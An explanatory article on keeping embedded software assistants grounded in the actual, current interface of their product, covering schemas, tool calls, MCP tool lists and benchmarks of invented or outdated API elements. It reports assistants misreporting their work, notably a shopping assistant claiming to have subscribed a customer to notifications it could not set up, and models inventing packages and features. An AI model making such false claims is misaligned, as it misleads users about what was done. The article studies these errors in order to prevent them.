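# Grounding embedded assistants in the actual interface of the software they serve

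## What an assistant inside a software product has to know

An embedded assistant is a language model built into a software product to answer questions about the product or operate it. In bookkeeping software, the assistant might explain how to cancel an invoice, or cancel it when the user asks. For both tasks, it needs the exact names used in the software. Directions to a menu item that doesn't exist are useless, and a command with a wrong field name may fail, or may run without doing what the user wanted.

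A product's interface is everything in it that a user or another program can use: endpoints, fields, parameters, settings, menus and buttons. Each named part is an element. An invented element is one that the assistant presents as real but the user's version lacks. Invented elements are a familiar fault of embedded assistants, and developers disagree about how to prevent them.

### An invoicing product as the example

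Alongside its screens, most business software has an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that other programs can send to it. Each request goes to an endpoint, an address for one kind of object or action. To get invoice 1041 from a fictional invoicing product, a program sends a request to the endpoint `/invoices/1041` and gets back a record made of fields, each with a name and a value. The field `due_date` might hold `2027-01-15`. Companies change their APIs over time and label each form as a version, so that older programs can keep using the version they were written for.

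The current version of the invoicing product is version 4, in which an invoice has five fields: `id`, `customer_id`, `due_date`, `status` and `note`. Accounts on a higher-priced plan also have `tax_region`. Version 3 had `reminder_days`, which set how long before the due date the customer got a reminder, but the company removed it. No version has had `late_fee_percent`, though the name sounds plausible because late fees are common on invoices.

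Real products change in the same way. Stripe's *Adds support for multiple (partial) payments on invoices* (2025) records that the payments company removed `paid`, `charge`, `payment_intent` and several other fields from its invoices in March 2025. A program written in February 2025 to read `paid` was correct at the time.

A schema is a machine-readable description of which fields and values an interface accepts. In JSON Schema, a widely used format, the version 4 invoice looks like this for an account on the basic plan:

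```json
{
  "title": "Invoice, version 4, basic plan",
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "id":          { "type": "string" },
    "customer_id": { "type": "string" },
    "due_date":    { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
    "status":      { "enum": ["draft", "sent", "paid"] },
    "note":        { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["id", "customer_id", "due_date", "status"],
  "additionalProperties": false
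}
```

`properties` lists the field names, each with a rule for its value; `status`, for instance, must be one of three words. The `required` line lists the fields that every invoice must include, so `note` is optional. The last line, `"additionalProperties": false`, matters most for questions about fields that do not exist. According to the JSON Schema documentation, `properties` ignores any field it does not list, so without the last line an invoice with an extra `late_fee_percent` would pass the check.

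### Memory, context and tool calls

An assistant can answer a question about invoices from parametric memory or from its context. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for Claude users, describes parametric memory as the facts that training left in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The context is the text the model receives when it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. Parametric memory doesn't update when a product later changes. If the training data held many pages about version 3 of the invoicing product and few about version 4, the model may well produce `reminder_days`, and it may not have learned that the field is obsolete.

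An embedded assistant's context begins to fill before the user types anything. The product's developer writes standing system instructions describing what the assistant is for and what it may do. These can conflict with what a user asks, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply. The developer can also add facts about the account, such as its version and plan. With retrieval, software finds the documentation or schema entries relevant to a question and adds them to the context.

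The model can also request information or actions through a tool call, a structured request to run a function with named arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the process into five steps. Suppose a user wants to move the due date of invoice 1041 to 15 January. The application sends the model this request and the definitions of the available tools, including an `update_invoice` function whose arguments follow a JSON Schema. The model returns a call to `update_invoice` with the `id` and the new `due_date`. The application runs the function and sends the result back to the model, which then replies to the user or makes another call.

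In this arrangement, the application, not the model, changes the invoice. A call that contains `reminder_days` is only text until the application acts on it, so the developer has a chance to block it. Advice in a chat window usually reaches the user without such a check. If the assistant wrongly tells a user to set `reminder_days` to 3, the user finds out only by trying it.

Access to a lookup tool does not guarantee that the model will use it. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude by default decides at each turn whether to call a tool, and it answers directly when a question concerns "stable knowledge". A question about an invoice field can seem to fit that description even when the field has changed. Developers can encourage lookups with a system instruction or require a tool call. The guide also warns that if a user asks about the weather without naming a place, a model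 may fill in New York. Checking the call against a schema will not catch an invented value like this if it has the right form.

Context also has a size limit, and tool definitions take up part of it. OpenAI suggests, as a soft rule, making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, with a search tool to load others when the model needs them. If a product has hundreds of endpoints, the model's context will often include only a fraction of the interface, so an element missing from the context may still exist in the product.

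### Four negative answers

A denial is a statement that a requested element does not exist in a named version. A basic-plan user of the invoicing product who asks for a field outside the five may need more than a denial, because the field can be missing for different reasons.

| Answer | Case | What the assistant needs in order to give it |
|---|---|---|
| It never existed | `late_fee_percent` | Schemas for every version and plan, or an equally full history |
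| It is gone from your version | `reminder_days` | The user's version 4 schema and a record of the field in version 3 |
| It exists, but not for your account | `tax_region` | The version 4 schema for the higher plan, and the user's own plan |
| I cannot tell | Any of these fields, when the assistant lacks the material above | A correct account of what is missing from its context |

What the user does next depends on whether a field never existed or was removed. Someone who learns that `late_fee_percent` never existed can stop searching and add the fee another way. A programmer whose old script sends `reminder_days` needs to know that the field used to be valid and whether anything replaced it. Stripe removed `application_fee_amount` and `transfer_data` from the invoice in March 2025, but programs can still reach them through the PaymentIntent, Stripe's record of a payment. If an assistant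 said only that the invoice has no such field, it would be correct, but the programmer wouldn't know where to look.

Users can get `tax_region` by changing plans. If the assistant said "version 4 has no `tax_region`", it would be making a false denial, which is a denial of an element that exists, and the user might give up on a feature they could have bought. "I cannot tell" is an abstention, in which the assistant declines to say whether the element exists. Whether to abstain depends on what information the assistant has, so adding the version 3 schema to the context can change the right answer from "I cannot tell" to "it is gone" even though the product hasn't changed.

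Web APIs already draw some of these distinctions through the numeric status codes that a server returns with each reply. *HTTP status codes*, from the project-management software maker Asana, assigns 402 to requests for something only premium organizations have, 403 to things the user has no access to, and 404 to unknown actions and objects that do not exist. A programmer's post in the Asana forum thread *Custom Fields Access Denying* includes a more specific error, `custom_fields_premium_only`, with a message that free users and guests cannot have custom fields. Queensland Government's *HTTP status references* prescribes 410 for something that an organization has removed permanently.

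The code 404 is ambiguous. Queensland Government uses it when nothing exists at an address, when something exists but the user must not know about it, and when nobody is certain whether anything ever existed there. The HTTP standard text that Parlov reproduces also lets a server return 404 to hide a forbidden resource. If an assistant tries an endpoint on the running software and gets a 404, it therefore has some reason to tell the user that the request does not work for them, but not yet that the endpoint never existed.

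### When absence from a schema justifies a denial

When the field is not in the assistant's schema, the assistant can safely answer "no" only if the schema is complete, current and the one this user has. That answer relies on what logicians call a closed-world assumption, which treats everything absent from the record as false. Under an open-world assumption, absence leaves the matter undecided.

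The schema file may be incomplete because it lists only the main fields and allows others. Even if the file is complete, retrieval may return only half of the invoice schema, and the model may treat that half as the whole. A schema that is complete for the API may also not cover what is on the screens. For example, a settings page could have a reminder switch even if the API has no reminder field.

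An assistant's knowledge of the interface also has to be current. Stripe's *Versioning* describes a new API version every month and, twice a year, a major release with breaking changes, which can stop existing programs from working. In early December 2026 the current version was 2026-11-18.endive. According to Stripe's *Changelog*, the September release removed the payment method types parameter from Payment Intents, Setup Intents and Checkout Sessions, so an assistant using a schema saved in August could recommend a parameter that no longer works in the new version. An outdated schema could also lead an assistant to deny that newer fields exist, such as `payments` and `amount_overpaid`, which Stripe added to invoices in the same release that removed `paid`.

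The newest schema can still be the wrong one. A customer who has stayed on version 3 of the invoicing product can use `reminder_days` today, and an assistant that denied this based on the version 4 schema would mislead them. At Stripe, knowing the account is not always enough to determine the version. Requests from the command-line program curl use the account's default version unless the user overrides it. Recent releases of the Python library use the version that was current when the release came out. Webhook events, the notifications that Stripe sends to a customer's server, can follow a third version that the customer chose when setting them up. A company's invoices may therefore have `paid` in one part of its code and not in another, and an assistant would have to find out which part the question is about.

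Even a schema that meets all three conditions only lets the assistant rule out a field for the user's own account. From the basic-plan schema above, the assistant can say "invoices on your account have no `tax_region` field", but not "version 4 has no `tax_region` field". It also cannot tell whether a missing field is old, premium or invented. To answer those questions, it needs the further material in the table. If it cannot establish that its schema is complete, current and the user's own, and cannot look further, it should abstain.

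### Four views on prevention

One view is that developers should put the relevant schema or documentation for the current interface in the context, so that the model can copy names instead of recalling them. A second is that they should use constrained decoding, which makes invalid calls impossible to generate by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the schema. A third is that they should let the model finish and then check its output against the schema or the running software. A fourth is that they should train the model to indicate when an element does not exist, or when it cannot tell whether one exists.

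A developer can combine these methods, so the disagreement is largely over which to rely on most and which errors each one misses. The conditions on the schema apply to all of them. If the developer of the invoicing product gave every customer's assistant the basic-plan schema, constrained decoding would prevent the assistant from setting `tax_region` for customers on the higher plan, who pay for that field, and validation against the same schema would reject any call that included it.

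## How assistants get an interface wrong, and how often

An assistant for the invoicing product could mislead its user without inventing anything. It could recommend `reminder_days` to a customer on version 4, misstate what the `paid` status means, or report that it had sent an invoice when it had no way of sending one. Checking API calls against the version 4 schema would stop the first error when it occurs in a call, but would not stop the other two. How useful this check is depends on which errors assistants make most often.

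### Four kinds of error

The most obvious error is inventing an element. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, to use `dotenv-vault-lite`, supposedly a code package on the public registry npm. The package does not exist, but the model gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip for it. Of the 17 models in the study, 16 failed on the same request.

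A model can also use an interface element from a different version of the software. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 use LangChain, a popular library for building AI applications, to write a program that answers questions about a PDF file. The model chose suitable components, but the program could not run because three of its import statements, the lines that load outside code, did not match the current version of LangChain. One tried to import `PyPDFLoader` from `langchain.document_loaders`, but that component is now in `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

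Sometimes an assistant describes a real, current element incorrectly. Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DOGBENCH*, describe an agent that was updating the documentation of Helm, a tool for installing software on server clusters. The agent wrote in its opening statement that Helm 4 defaults to Server-Side Apply, a method in which the server merges the changes, for both new installations and upgrades. But software first installed with Helm 3 keeps the older method after an upgrade unless the user switches, which the agent explained only further down the page.

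Finally, an assistant can claim to have done something that the product cannot do. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) tested a shopping assistant with simulated customers, one of whom asked for an email when a bedding set was back in stock. The assistant replied, "I've subscribed you to restock notifications," though it had no way to do so. A check on tool calls will miss a claim like this if the model makes it without calling a tool.

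An invented element can be hard to tell from an outdated one. Majdoub and colleagues examined 100 generated programs that used fast-changing AI libraries and found 228 import errors. In 93 cases, the program tried to import a real component from the wrong location, and in 28 it tried to import something that did not exist. Another 17 errors involved outdated forms, and the remaining 90 were missing or unused imports. Some of the 93 wrong locations used to be right and others may never have been, so the count does not show how many errors came from old versions. It does suggest that with fast-changing libraries, models get a real component's location wrong more often than they invent a component.

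### What earlier models could recall

Daniel Maninger and colleagues measured how well models remember web APIs in *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025). Their benchmark, WAPIIBench, has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of four APIs: 174 for the chat service Slack, 167 for Asana, 37 for Google Calendar and 17 for Google Sheets. One task is to create a calendar with a given name and time zone. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the tasks and the correct requests from the APIs' specifications, and the researchers then checked every one by hand and fixed 58.

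The prompt gave each model the name of the API, the task and the first lines of a JavaScript program to complete. It did not include the API's specification; Slack's alone runs to about 126,000 tokens, more than most of these models' context windows could hold. Test software then ran the completed program, intercepted the request before it reached a real server, and compared it with both the correct request and the specification. A URL counted as illegal if the specification did not define it, and an argument if the specification did not permit it for the endpoint the model was using.

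Among the open models whose code ran, between 14% and 39% of URLs were illegal. When the models were given the right endpoint and had to supply only the arguments, between 6% and 31% of arguments were illegal. For GPT-4o, included as an upper bound, 9% of URLs and 5% of arguments were illegal. The best open model solved 30% of the tasks when it had to find the endpoint and 40% when it was given the endpoint, compared with 60% and 77% for GPT-4o.

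All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are history and say little about how often a current model would fail. The way the errors divide is still informative. A request can also go wrong by using a URL that exists but does not fit the task, and subtraction gives the size of that group:

| Model | Correct URL | Real URL, wrong for the task | Illegal URL |
|---|---|---|---|
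| CodeT5+ (16 billion parameters) | 32% | 29% | 39% |
| Code Llama (70 billion parameters) | 72% | 13% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 13% | 9% |

The weakest of the three models produced more illegal URLs than real URLs used in the wrong place. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, so even in 2024 a strong model working from memory could choose the wrong real endpoint more often than it made one up.

"Illegal" is also a wider category than "invented". It includes arguments that belong to a different endpoint of the same API and correct ideas with a spelling mistake. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that tests retrieval and constrained decoding on the same tasks, makes this point about its own similar count. The difference hardly matters to the server, which may reject all of them. But a user who wants to know whether a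 feature exists needs a different answer when a field is misspelled than when it is imaginary.

### Whether misdescription has overtaken invention

A more recent benchmark, DoGBench (Liu et al., September 2026), tests whether agents can write software documentation that an experienced technical writer would accept. Each agent gets a project's code and documentation, along with either a code change or a report of something missing from the documentation. It must then submit edits or decide that none are needed. The agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best scored 47.3 out of 100.

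In a separate audit of 1,267 patches, Liu and colleagues found fabricated content, such as invented flags and endpoints, in 6.1%. Technical inaccuracies, which misstate how a real interface behaves, appeared in 36.6%. In many of these, as in the Helm error, the agent presented behavior that holds only under narrow conditions as the general rule. The agents' logs help explain why. In 33.1% of submissions, the agent found related material but stopped before reaching the code, schema or test that would have settled the matter, and filled the gap with a plausible assumption.

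*Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) tested whether models could work out what an unfamiliar API does by calling it with inputs of their own choosing. Only 0.7% of the three strongest models' failures involved reasoning from made-up results. The models had more trouble choosing informative inputs. They tried too narrow a range and arrived at partly correct accounts that missed major aspects of what the API did.

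It would be easy to conclude that models used to invent elements and now misdescribe real ones. WAPIIBench and DoGBench cannot establish that, because they differ in much more than date:

- The WAPIIBench models worked from memory, while the DoGBench agents could search the product's own code.
- WAPIIBench gives a share of URLs or arguments. DoGBench gives a share of whole patches, each of which may mention dozens of elements. A single invented flag puts a patch among the 6.1%, however many correct ones surround it.
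- WAPIIBench scored requests and had no explanations to score, so it offers no earlier figure to set beside the 36.6%.
- Software compared each WAPIIBench request with a specification. The DoGBench categories required judgment, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a fabrication and an inaccuracy is not always clear.

Testing newer models that still answer from memory is a better way to separate the effect of newer models from the effect of access to the code. Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open models released between 2023 and 2026. They wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfill, either because the task was mathematically impossible or because the request named a package, feature or version that did not exist. When the request named something nonexistent, the four smallest models wrote baseless code 88% of the time and the five largest 61% of the time.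 DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, failed on all 22 requests that named a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package. MiniMax-M3 did best, writing baseless code for 31% of the requests that named nonexistent packages and features.

The study left out the strongest proprietary models, and each of these requests contained a false name. On 91 similar requests that had a solution, only 5% of responses contained invented material. Even so, recent models clearly can still invent elements at a high rate when they have nothing to look up and the user has supplied a plausible name. This is common for embedded assistants, because users often half remember what a setting is called.

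*RubberDuckBench* (2026), which tests coding assistants on questions about code, is another reason not to rely on the 6.1%. On average, models hallucinated in their answers to 58.3% of the questions. The benchmark has only 15 questions. Its count covers made-up information about a project or library in general, so it is probably more comparable to both DoGBench categories combined than to fabrication alone.

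Access to the interface probably matters more than the age of the model. An assistant that can read the current schema and documentation will probably misdescribe real elements more often than it invents new ones. Without that material, invented elements remain a serious problem.

### Why models guess

Models do worst on interfaces that seldom appear in their training data. On WAPIIBench, each model was good at some APIs and bad at others, and most did best on Google Calendar. The researchers attribute this to how often each API appears in the training data. Their follow-up added 28 tasks taken from public code on GitHub, which contains mostly common uses of well-known APIs. The open models got 47% of these right on average, compared with 13% of the original tasks. They still produced undefined endpoints in 29% of cases, compared with 31% before, so familiarity helped them find the right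 answer but did little to stop them from guessing when they didn't find it. CloudAPIBench, a benchmark of calls to cloud services, also separates common calls from rare ones.

A company's own product may hardly appear in the training data. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) names private code and proprietary APIs as places where models are especially likely to fabricate. An embedded assistant also has less freedom than a programmer's assistant to avoid unfamiliar parts of an interface. Maninger and colleagues suggest that a model free to pick an endpoint can use one it remembers, whereas a model given a fixed endpoint has to supply arguments for something it may never have seen. Similarly, when a user asks about a particular screen in the invoicing product, the assistant has to answer about that screen, even if it has never seen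 it.

Regular naming makes the guesses convincing. If `/invoices/1041` returns an invoice, `/customers/88` very likely returns a customer. A model that follows this pattern can also produce `/reminders/12`, which looks just as plausible but may not exist. The shopping assistant that Lu and colleagues tested built web addresses from product titles in this way. Such a guess has no visible flaw that might prompt the model to stop. In tests by Dasu and colleagues, models failed on 14% of requests with a misspelled real package name, but on 94% of requests with a well-formed name that nobody had published on npm.

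Training data also mixes versions, so a model may still produce `reminder_days`. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues of eight Python libraries, in which models used deprecated functions, which a library's makers have told programmers to stop using, at rates of 25% to 38%. Telling the model which version to write for does not reliably fix this. The same paper cites GitChameleon 2.0, a benchmark of version-specific programming tasks, on which leading models at the time had success rates of only 48% to 51%.

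These causes explain where a wrong name comes from, but not why the model doesn't reply that it doesn't know. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers part of an answer, based on the internal activity of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found a circuit, on by default, that leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. When a question mentions something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities becomes active and suppresses that circuit. By activating such features artificially, the researchers got the model to state that Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognize, plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention if the model recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about the person.

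An API element could trigger the same mistake. "Invoice" and "late fee" are familiar terms, and a model may have been trained on thousands of mentions of the product without learning the fields of version 4. Anthropic studied questions about people, so applying its findings to software is an inference, though a natural one.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model answerable and unanswerable questions and compared how strongly it leaned toward answering and toward abstaining before it produced its first word. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, even though their internal activity distinguished these from the answerable ones well above chance. The parts of the network that promote answering acted in earlier layers, while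 those that promote abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. The models were small and the questions did not concern software, but Dasu and colleagues saw similar behavior in models' output. In about 19% of the failures they recorded, the model wrote a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway.

The user's phrasing also affects how often models get an interface wrong. Dasu and colleagues framed their requests in ten ways. Models wrote baseless code for 64% of requests presented as examples for internal documentation, 44% of those phrased as a quick question, and 43% of those from someone learning the language. Telling an assistant to "set the late fee to 2%" presumes that the field exists, much as asking for a documentation example does, and may get a worse answer than asking whether invoices can have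 late fees.

### When the product changes to fit the guess

In 2025 a wrong guess by an outside chatbot led Soundslice to change its software, which turns photographs of sheet music into notation that people can play back and edit. Holovaty (2025) recounts in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that he found screenshots of ChatGPT conversations among the uploads in the company's error logs. They showed ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music in plain text, which Soundslice had never supported. He was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and it told him to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that around 5 to 10 of these images arrived each day for a month or two.

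The company considered posting disclaimers but decided to build the importer instead. Holovaty was glad to add a useful tool but felt that ChatGPT's false claims had forced the company to build it. He asked, "Should we really be developing features in response to misinformation?" The programmer Simon Willison (2025) commented that building the importer was easier than persuading OpenAI to correct ChatGPT.

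Building the feature was a reasonable decision for Soundslice. New customers kept arriving with the same clear request, a bad import did little harm because they could correct it in the editor, and the company had no control over ChatGPT. A developer who runs an embedded assistant can change what that assistant sees, and correcting it is usually less work than building and maintaining a feature. Repeated guesses are still worth recording, since they may reveal a confusing name or a real demand.

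In the invoicing product, the developer could reasonably accept `invoice_due_date` as a second name for `due_date` if models kept producing it, because the name can hardly mean anything else. Supporting `late_fee_percent` would be harder, because someone would have to decide whether the fee applies once or every month and whether it covers tax, and check what the law allows. Customers who had relied on the assistant's guess might each have expected something different. The worst solution would be to accept the field and ignore it, because the request would succeed and the customer would believe that late payers were being charged.

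Dasu and colleagues warn that attackers can also turn a package name invented by a model into a real package by registering it. If an attacker registered `dotenv-vault-lite`, the install command that DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied would start to work and install the attacker's code.

Assistants can still misdescribe the feature now that it exists. According to Soundslice's help page, the importer detects slides and vibrato but not bends, chord names or lyrics, and it turns every note into a quarter note because ASCII tablature does not specify rhythm. A chatbot is now correct to send guitarists to Soundslice with their tablature, but it is wrong if it tells them that the rhythm will come through.

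## The case for showing the assistant the current interface

Soundslice had no way to correct ChatGPT, so it changed its own product. A company with an embedded assistant can instead put the current interface into the model's context with each question. The company already has the schema and usually knows which customer is asking.

The main argument for showing the assistant the current interface is that interfaces change faster than developers retrain models. Models' knowledge also lags behind their training cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined which versions of software libraries ten models specify when they write code from memory. The median version predated the model's cutoff by 9 to 31 months, depending on the model, and by about 16 months for GPT-5.4. The likely reason is that the newest version always has the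 least written about it. If so, more frequent retraining would reduce the lag but not eliminate it.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. The models had to fill in missing calls in real code, name functions from their descriptions and recall functions' parameters. On functions that had never changed, accuracy was about the same for every version. On functions that developers had added, removed or modified, accuracy was lower for newer releases, and even GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower than on unchanged ones.

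The models in this test had no tools or extended reasoning, so an agent that looks things up could do better. But Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. If it does not detect a change, it falls back on a familiar function, which often still runs, so nothing prompts it to check. This is a reason to supply the schema by default instead of waiting for the model to request it.

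### Finding the right schema entry

Suppose a customer on the basic plan asks the invoicing assistant to remind a client three days before the due date. Before the model sees the request, the application should identify the account from the login and look up its version, its plan and the user's permissions in the company's records. These records are more reliable than the conversation, because few users know which API version their company is on. If the version depends on the program rather than the account, as it can at Stripe, the assistant has to ask which program the question is about or find the version in a failed request.

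In LibEvoBench, models filled in calls 10 to 20 points more accurately when given a description of the required function with its name removed. Adding the version number as well made no measurable difference for any model family. This is further evidence that telling an assistant "this customer uses version 4" is no substitute for giving it the version 4 schema.

Next, software selects the schema entries. It should filter them by version and plan before searching by topic. Otherwise, a search for reminders would probably rank the version 3 page on `reminder_days` first, and the model would receive an accurate page about a field this customer can't use. The old page is still useful for explaining that the field is gone, if its version is clearly labeled.

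Retrieving the whole invoice schema is better than retrieving only the fields that match the question. Its five fields take up little room, and a complete list lets the assistant say that there is no sixth. The assistant also needs documentation to explain what a field does. In Coelho's (2026) interview, *MCP Predictable Release Cycles, EU Recommends OpenAPI, and more with Lorna Mitchell*, Mitchell, who helps maintain the OpenAPI standard for describing web APIs, says she is adding support for several documentation links per operation, up from one. An application could then follow an endpoint's links instead of searching for pages that look relevant.

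A schema lists the three values that `status` can hold, but not which one applies to invoice 1041 today or whether the customer changed plans a minute ago. To get the account's current state, the assistant has to query the running product.

### Listing tools through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. The invoicing company would run an MCP server, and the assistant's application would be the client. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next.

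Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client sends a `tools/list` request and receives each tool's name, description and argument schema. For a basic-plan customer, the main part of the reply might look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [
    {
      "name": "update_invoice",
      "description": "Change the due date or note of an invoice",
      "inputSchema": {
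        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "id":       { "type": "string" },
          "due_date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
          "note":     { "type": "string" }
        },
        "required": ["id"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    }
  ],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "private"
}
```

With this reply in its context, the model has the exact argument names, and `reminder_days` is not among them. The list can also depend on the credentials sent with the request. For example, a bookkeeper who is allowed to read invoices but not change them might get a `get_invoice` tool but no `update_invoice` tool.

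Filtering keeps unusable tools out of the context, but the model then can't tell whether a tool is missing because the bookkeeper lacks permission or because the product lacks the function. It may wrongly tell the bookkeeper that the product can't change invoices. The developer can prevent this by adding the user's permissions and a summary of what other roles and plans include to the context. The tool list also covers only what the assistant can do. If the product has a button for voiding invoices but no matching tool, the assistant should say that it can't void the invoice itself, and check the documentation before saying that the user can't either.

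A tool list can go out of date during a conversation, and MCP deals with this partly through an expiry time. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines `ttlMs` as the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh, which is five minutes in the example. The value is only a hint, because the server may change its tools sooner. The `cacheScope` field, which controls sharing, is `private` here, so a cache may reuse the reply only for requests with the same authorization. If the company marked the reply `public` by mistake, a shared cache could give the basic-plan list to a customer on the higher plan.

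The server can also announce changes, as Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) describes. The client sends a `subscriptions/listen` request naming the kinds of change to follow, and the server confirms which of them it will report. When the tools change, the server sends `notifications/tools/list_changed`. This notice does not contain the new list, so the client has to send `tools/list` again. If the connection drops, the client must subscribe again to receive further notices.

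These mechanisms only work if the client uses them. The client can choose whether to honor the expiry time, according to *Caching hints* in the documentation for Model Context Protocol's official Python library. A post in *MCP*, a thread about ignored change notices on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a server that offers a login tool first and the user's own tools after login. If the client ignores the notice, the user has to restart the session to get those tools. The July revision ended lists that vary by connection (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and servers now vary them by credentials. A customer who upgrades mid-conversation could still have the same problem.

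Clients may also fetch the list early if a call fails unexpectedly because the server does not recognize the tool or its arguments. An embedded assistant that gets an "unknown tool" error should fetch the list again before telling the user that a function does not exist.

### What the user sees on screen

Many questions to an embedded assistant concern the screen rather than the API. A user who wants to know where to turn on reminders needs the name of a menu, which an API schema doesn't contain. Help pages describe menus, but usually as they appear on a standard screen, which may differ from the user's. Menus can depend on the plan and the user's role. Companies also release features gradually with feature flags, which are settings that turn a feature on for only some accounts. Two customers on the same version and plan may therefore see different menus.

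The application has this information and can put a short description of it in the assistant's context. For invoice 1041, the description might list the menu entries and buttons by their exact labels, along with the features enabled for the account. If the Send button is inactive because the customer has no email address, the description should include that reason, or the assistant will have to guess. The labels should be in the user's language, since someone who uses the product in German will not find a button called "Send". A screenshot would capture the labels, but not the contents of closed menus or the reason a button is inactive.

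A description of the open page has the same limit as a partial schema. If the reminder switch is on a settings page, the assistant can't conclude from the invoice page that the switch doesn't exist. It also needs a map of the pages this user can open and the settings on each. The company could publish the map as an MCP resource, which is a file or other data that a server lets clients read. Clients can subscribe to changes in a particular resource, so the server could notify them whenever the company switches on a feature for that account. Each question should include a new description of the open page, because the user may have changed pages.

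### How much documentation helps

The evidence on supplying documentation comes mainly from programming. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, introduced CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each require a call to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They classed a call as rare if it occurs at most 10 times in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code used to train models, and as common if it occurs more than 100 times. They counted a call as valid if its name and arguments fit the documented function.

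The strongest model they tested was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results are now history:

| What GPT-4o received | Valid rare calls | Valid medium-frequency calls | Valid common calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 38.58% | 78.67% | 93.66% |
| One page for every call | 47.94% | 53.33% | 54.63% |
| A page only when needed | 55.43% | 82.00% | 94.15% |

When every call got a documentation page, GPT-4o first wrote a call from memory. Software used that call as a search query and added the page it found to the prompt, and the model tried again. The researchers deliberately set the search to find the right page only half the time, so the increase from 38.58% to 47.94% on rare calls shows that documentation can help even with poor retrieval. On common calls, most of which GPT-4o could already write correctly, the irrelevant pages lowered its score by 39 points.

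The software checked GPT-4o's first attempt and fetched documentation only if the call was missing from an index of real calls, or if the model had given any part of the call's name a probability below 0.8. It fetched documentation for 3% of common calls and 51% of rare ones.

In a separate test, Jain and colleagues always gave StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, the right page. Its share of valid calls across the whole benchmark rose from 41.80% to 88.75%. Nearly all of the gain came from the specification, which consists of the call's name and its required and optional arguments. The model reached 86.82% with the specification alone, which averaged 53 tokens, compared with 685 for the full page. It reached 52.73% with only the name. The schema of an embedded assistant's product usually contains this kind of specification already. Even with the full page, 11% of the calls were invalid, because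 the model can still write any name under retrieval, unlike under constrained decoding.

Irrelevant pages should also be less of a problem for an embedded assistant. Documentation made StarCoder2-3B worse at common calls unless the search found the right page more than 80% of the time. A developer who knows the user's version and the object in question can look up the schema entry directly instead of searching for it.

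Retrieving only when needed is risky for interfaces that change, because it depends on some sign that the model is wrong or unsure, and a model with outdated knowledge often shows no such sign. Even in this test, GPT-4o's first attempt was invalid for 61% of the rare tasks but led to a search for only 51%, so for at least 10% of them the model made an error and the software looked nothing up. If the relevant schema is short and the application can find it by exact lookup, it should be in the context every time. Selective retrieval makes more sense for long documentation pages that come from a less reliable search.

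### When memory and the page disagree

The main objection to this approach is that a model may rely on what it learned in training even when the prompt includes the correct documentation. *When LLMs Lag Behind*, published in April 2026, tested this with 270 changes to popular Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023. The changes comprised 128 modified functions, 97 new ones and 45 deprecated or removed ones. The 11 models, which included GPT-4o mini and several sizes of Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, had finished training before those releases. Each model had to write a short program using the changed function or its replacement. The prompt contained a description of the change, either alone or with the function's full documentation.

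A second model judged whether each program adopted the change at least in part, and the researchers then ran the programs that did. With only the description, 74.64% of programs adopted the change, and 42.55% of those ran. With full documentation, the figures were 92.87% and 66.36%. If programs that ignored the change also count as failures, about 34% succeeded with the description alone and 58% with the documentation.

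The researchers then had the models reason step by step and review their own code for problems such as old functions and invented arguments. With these changes, about 74% of adopting programs ran, a relative gain of 11% that came mostly from the review.

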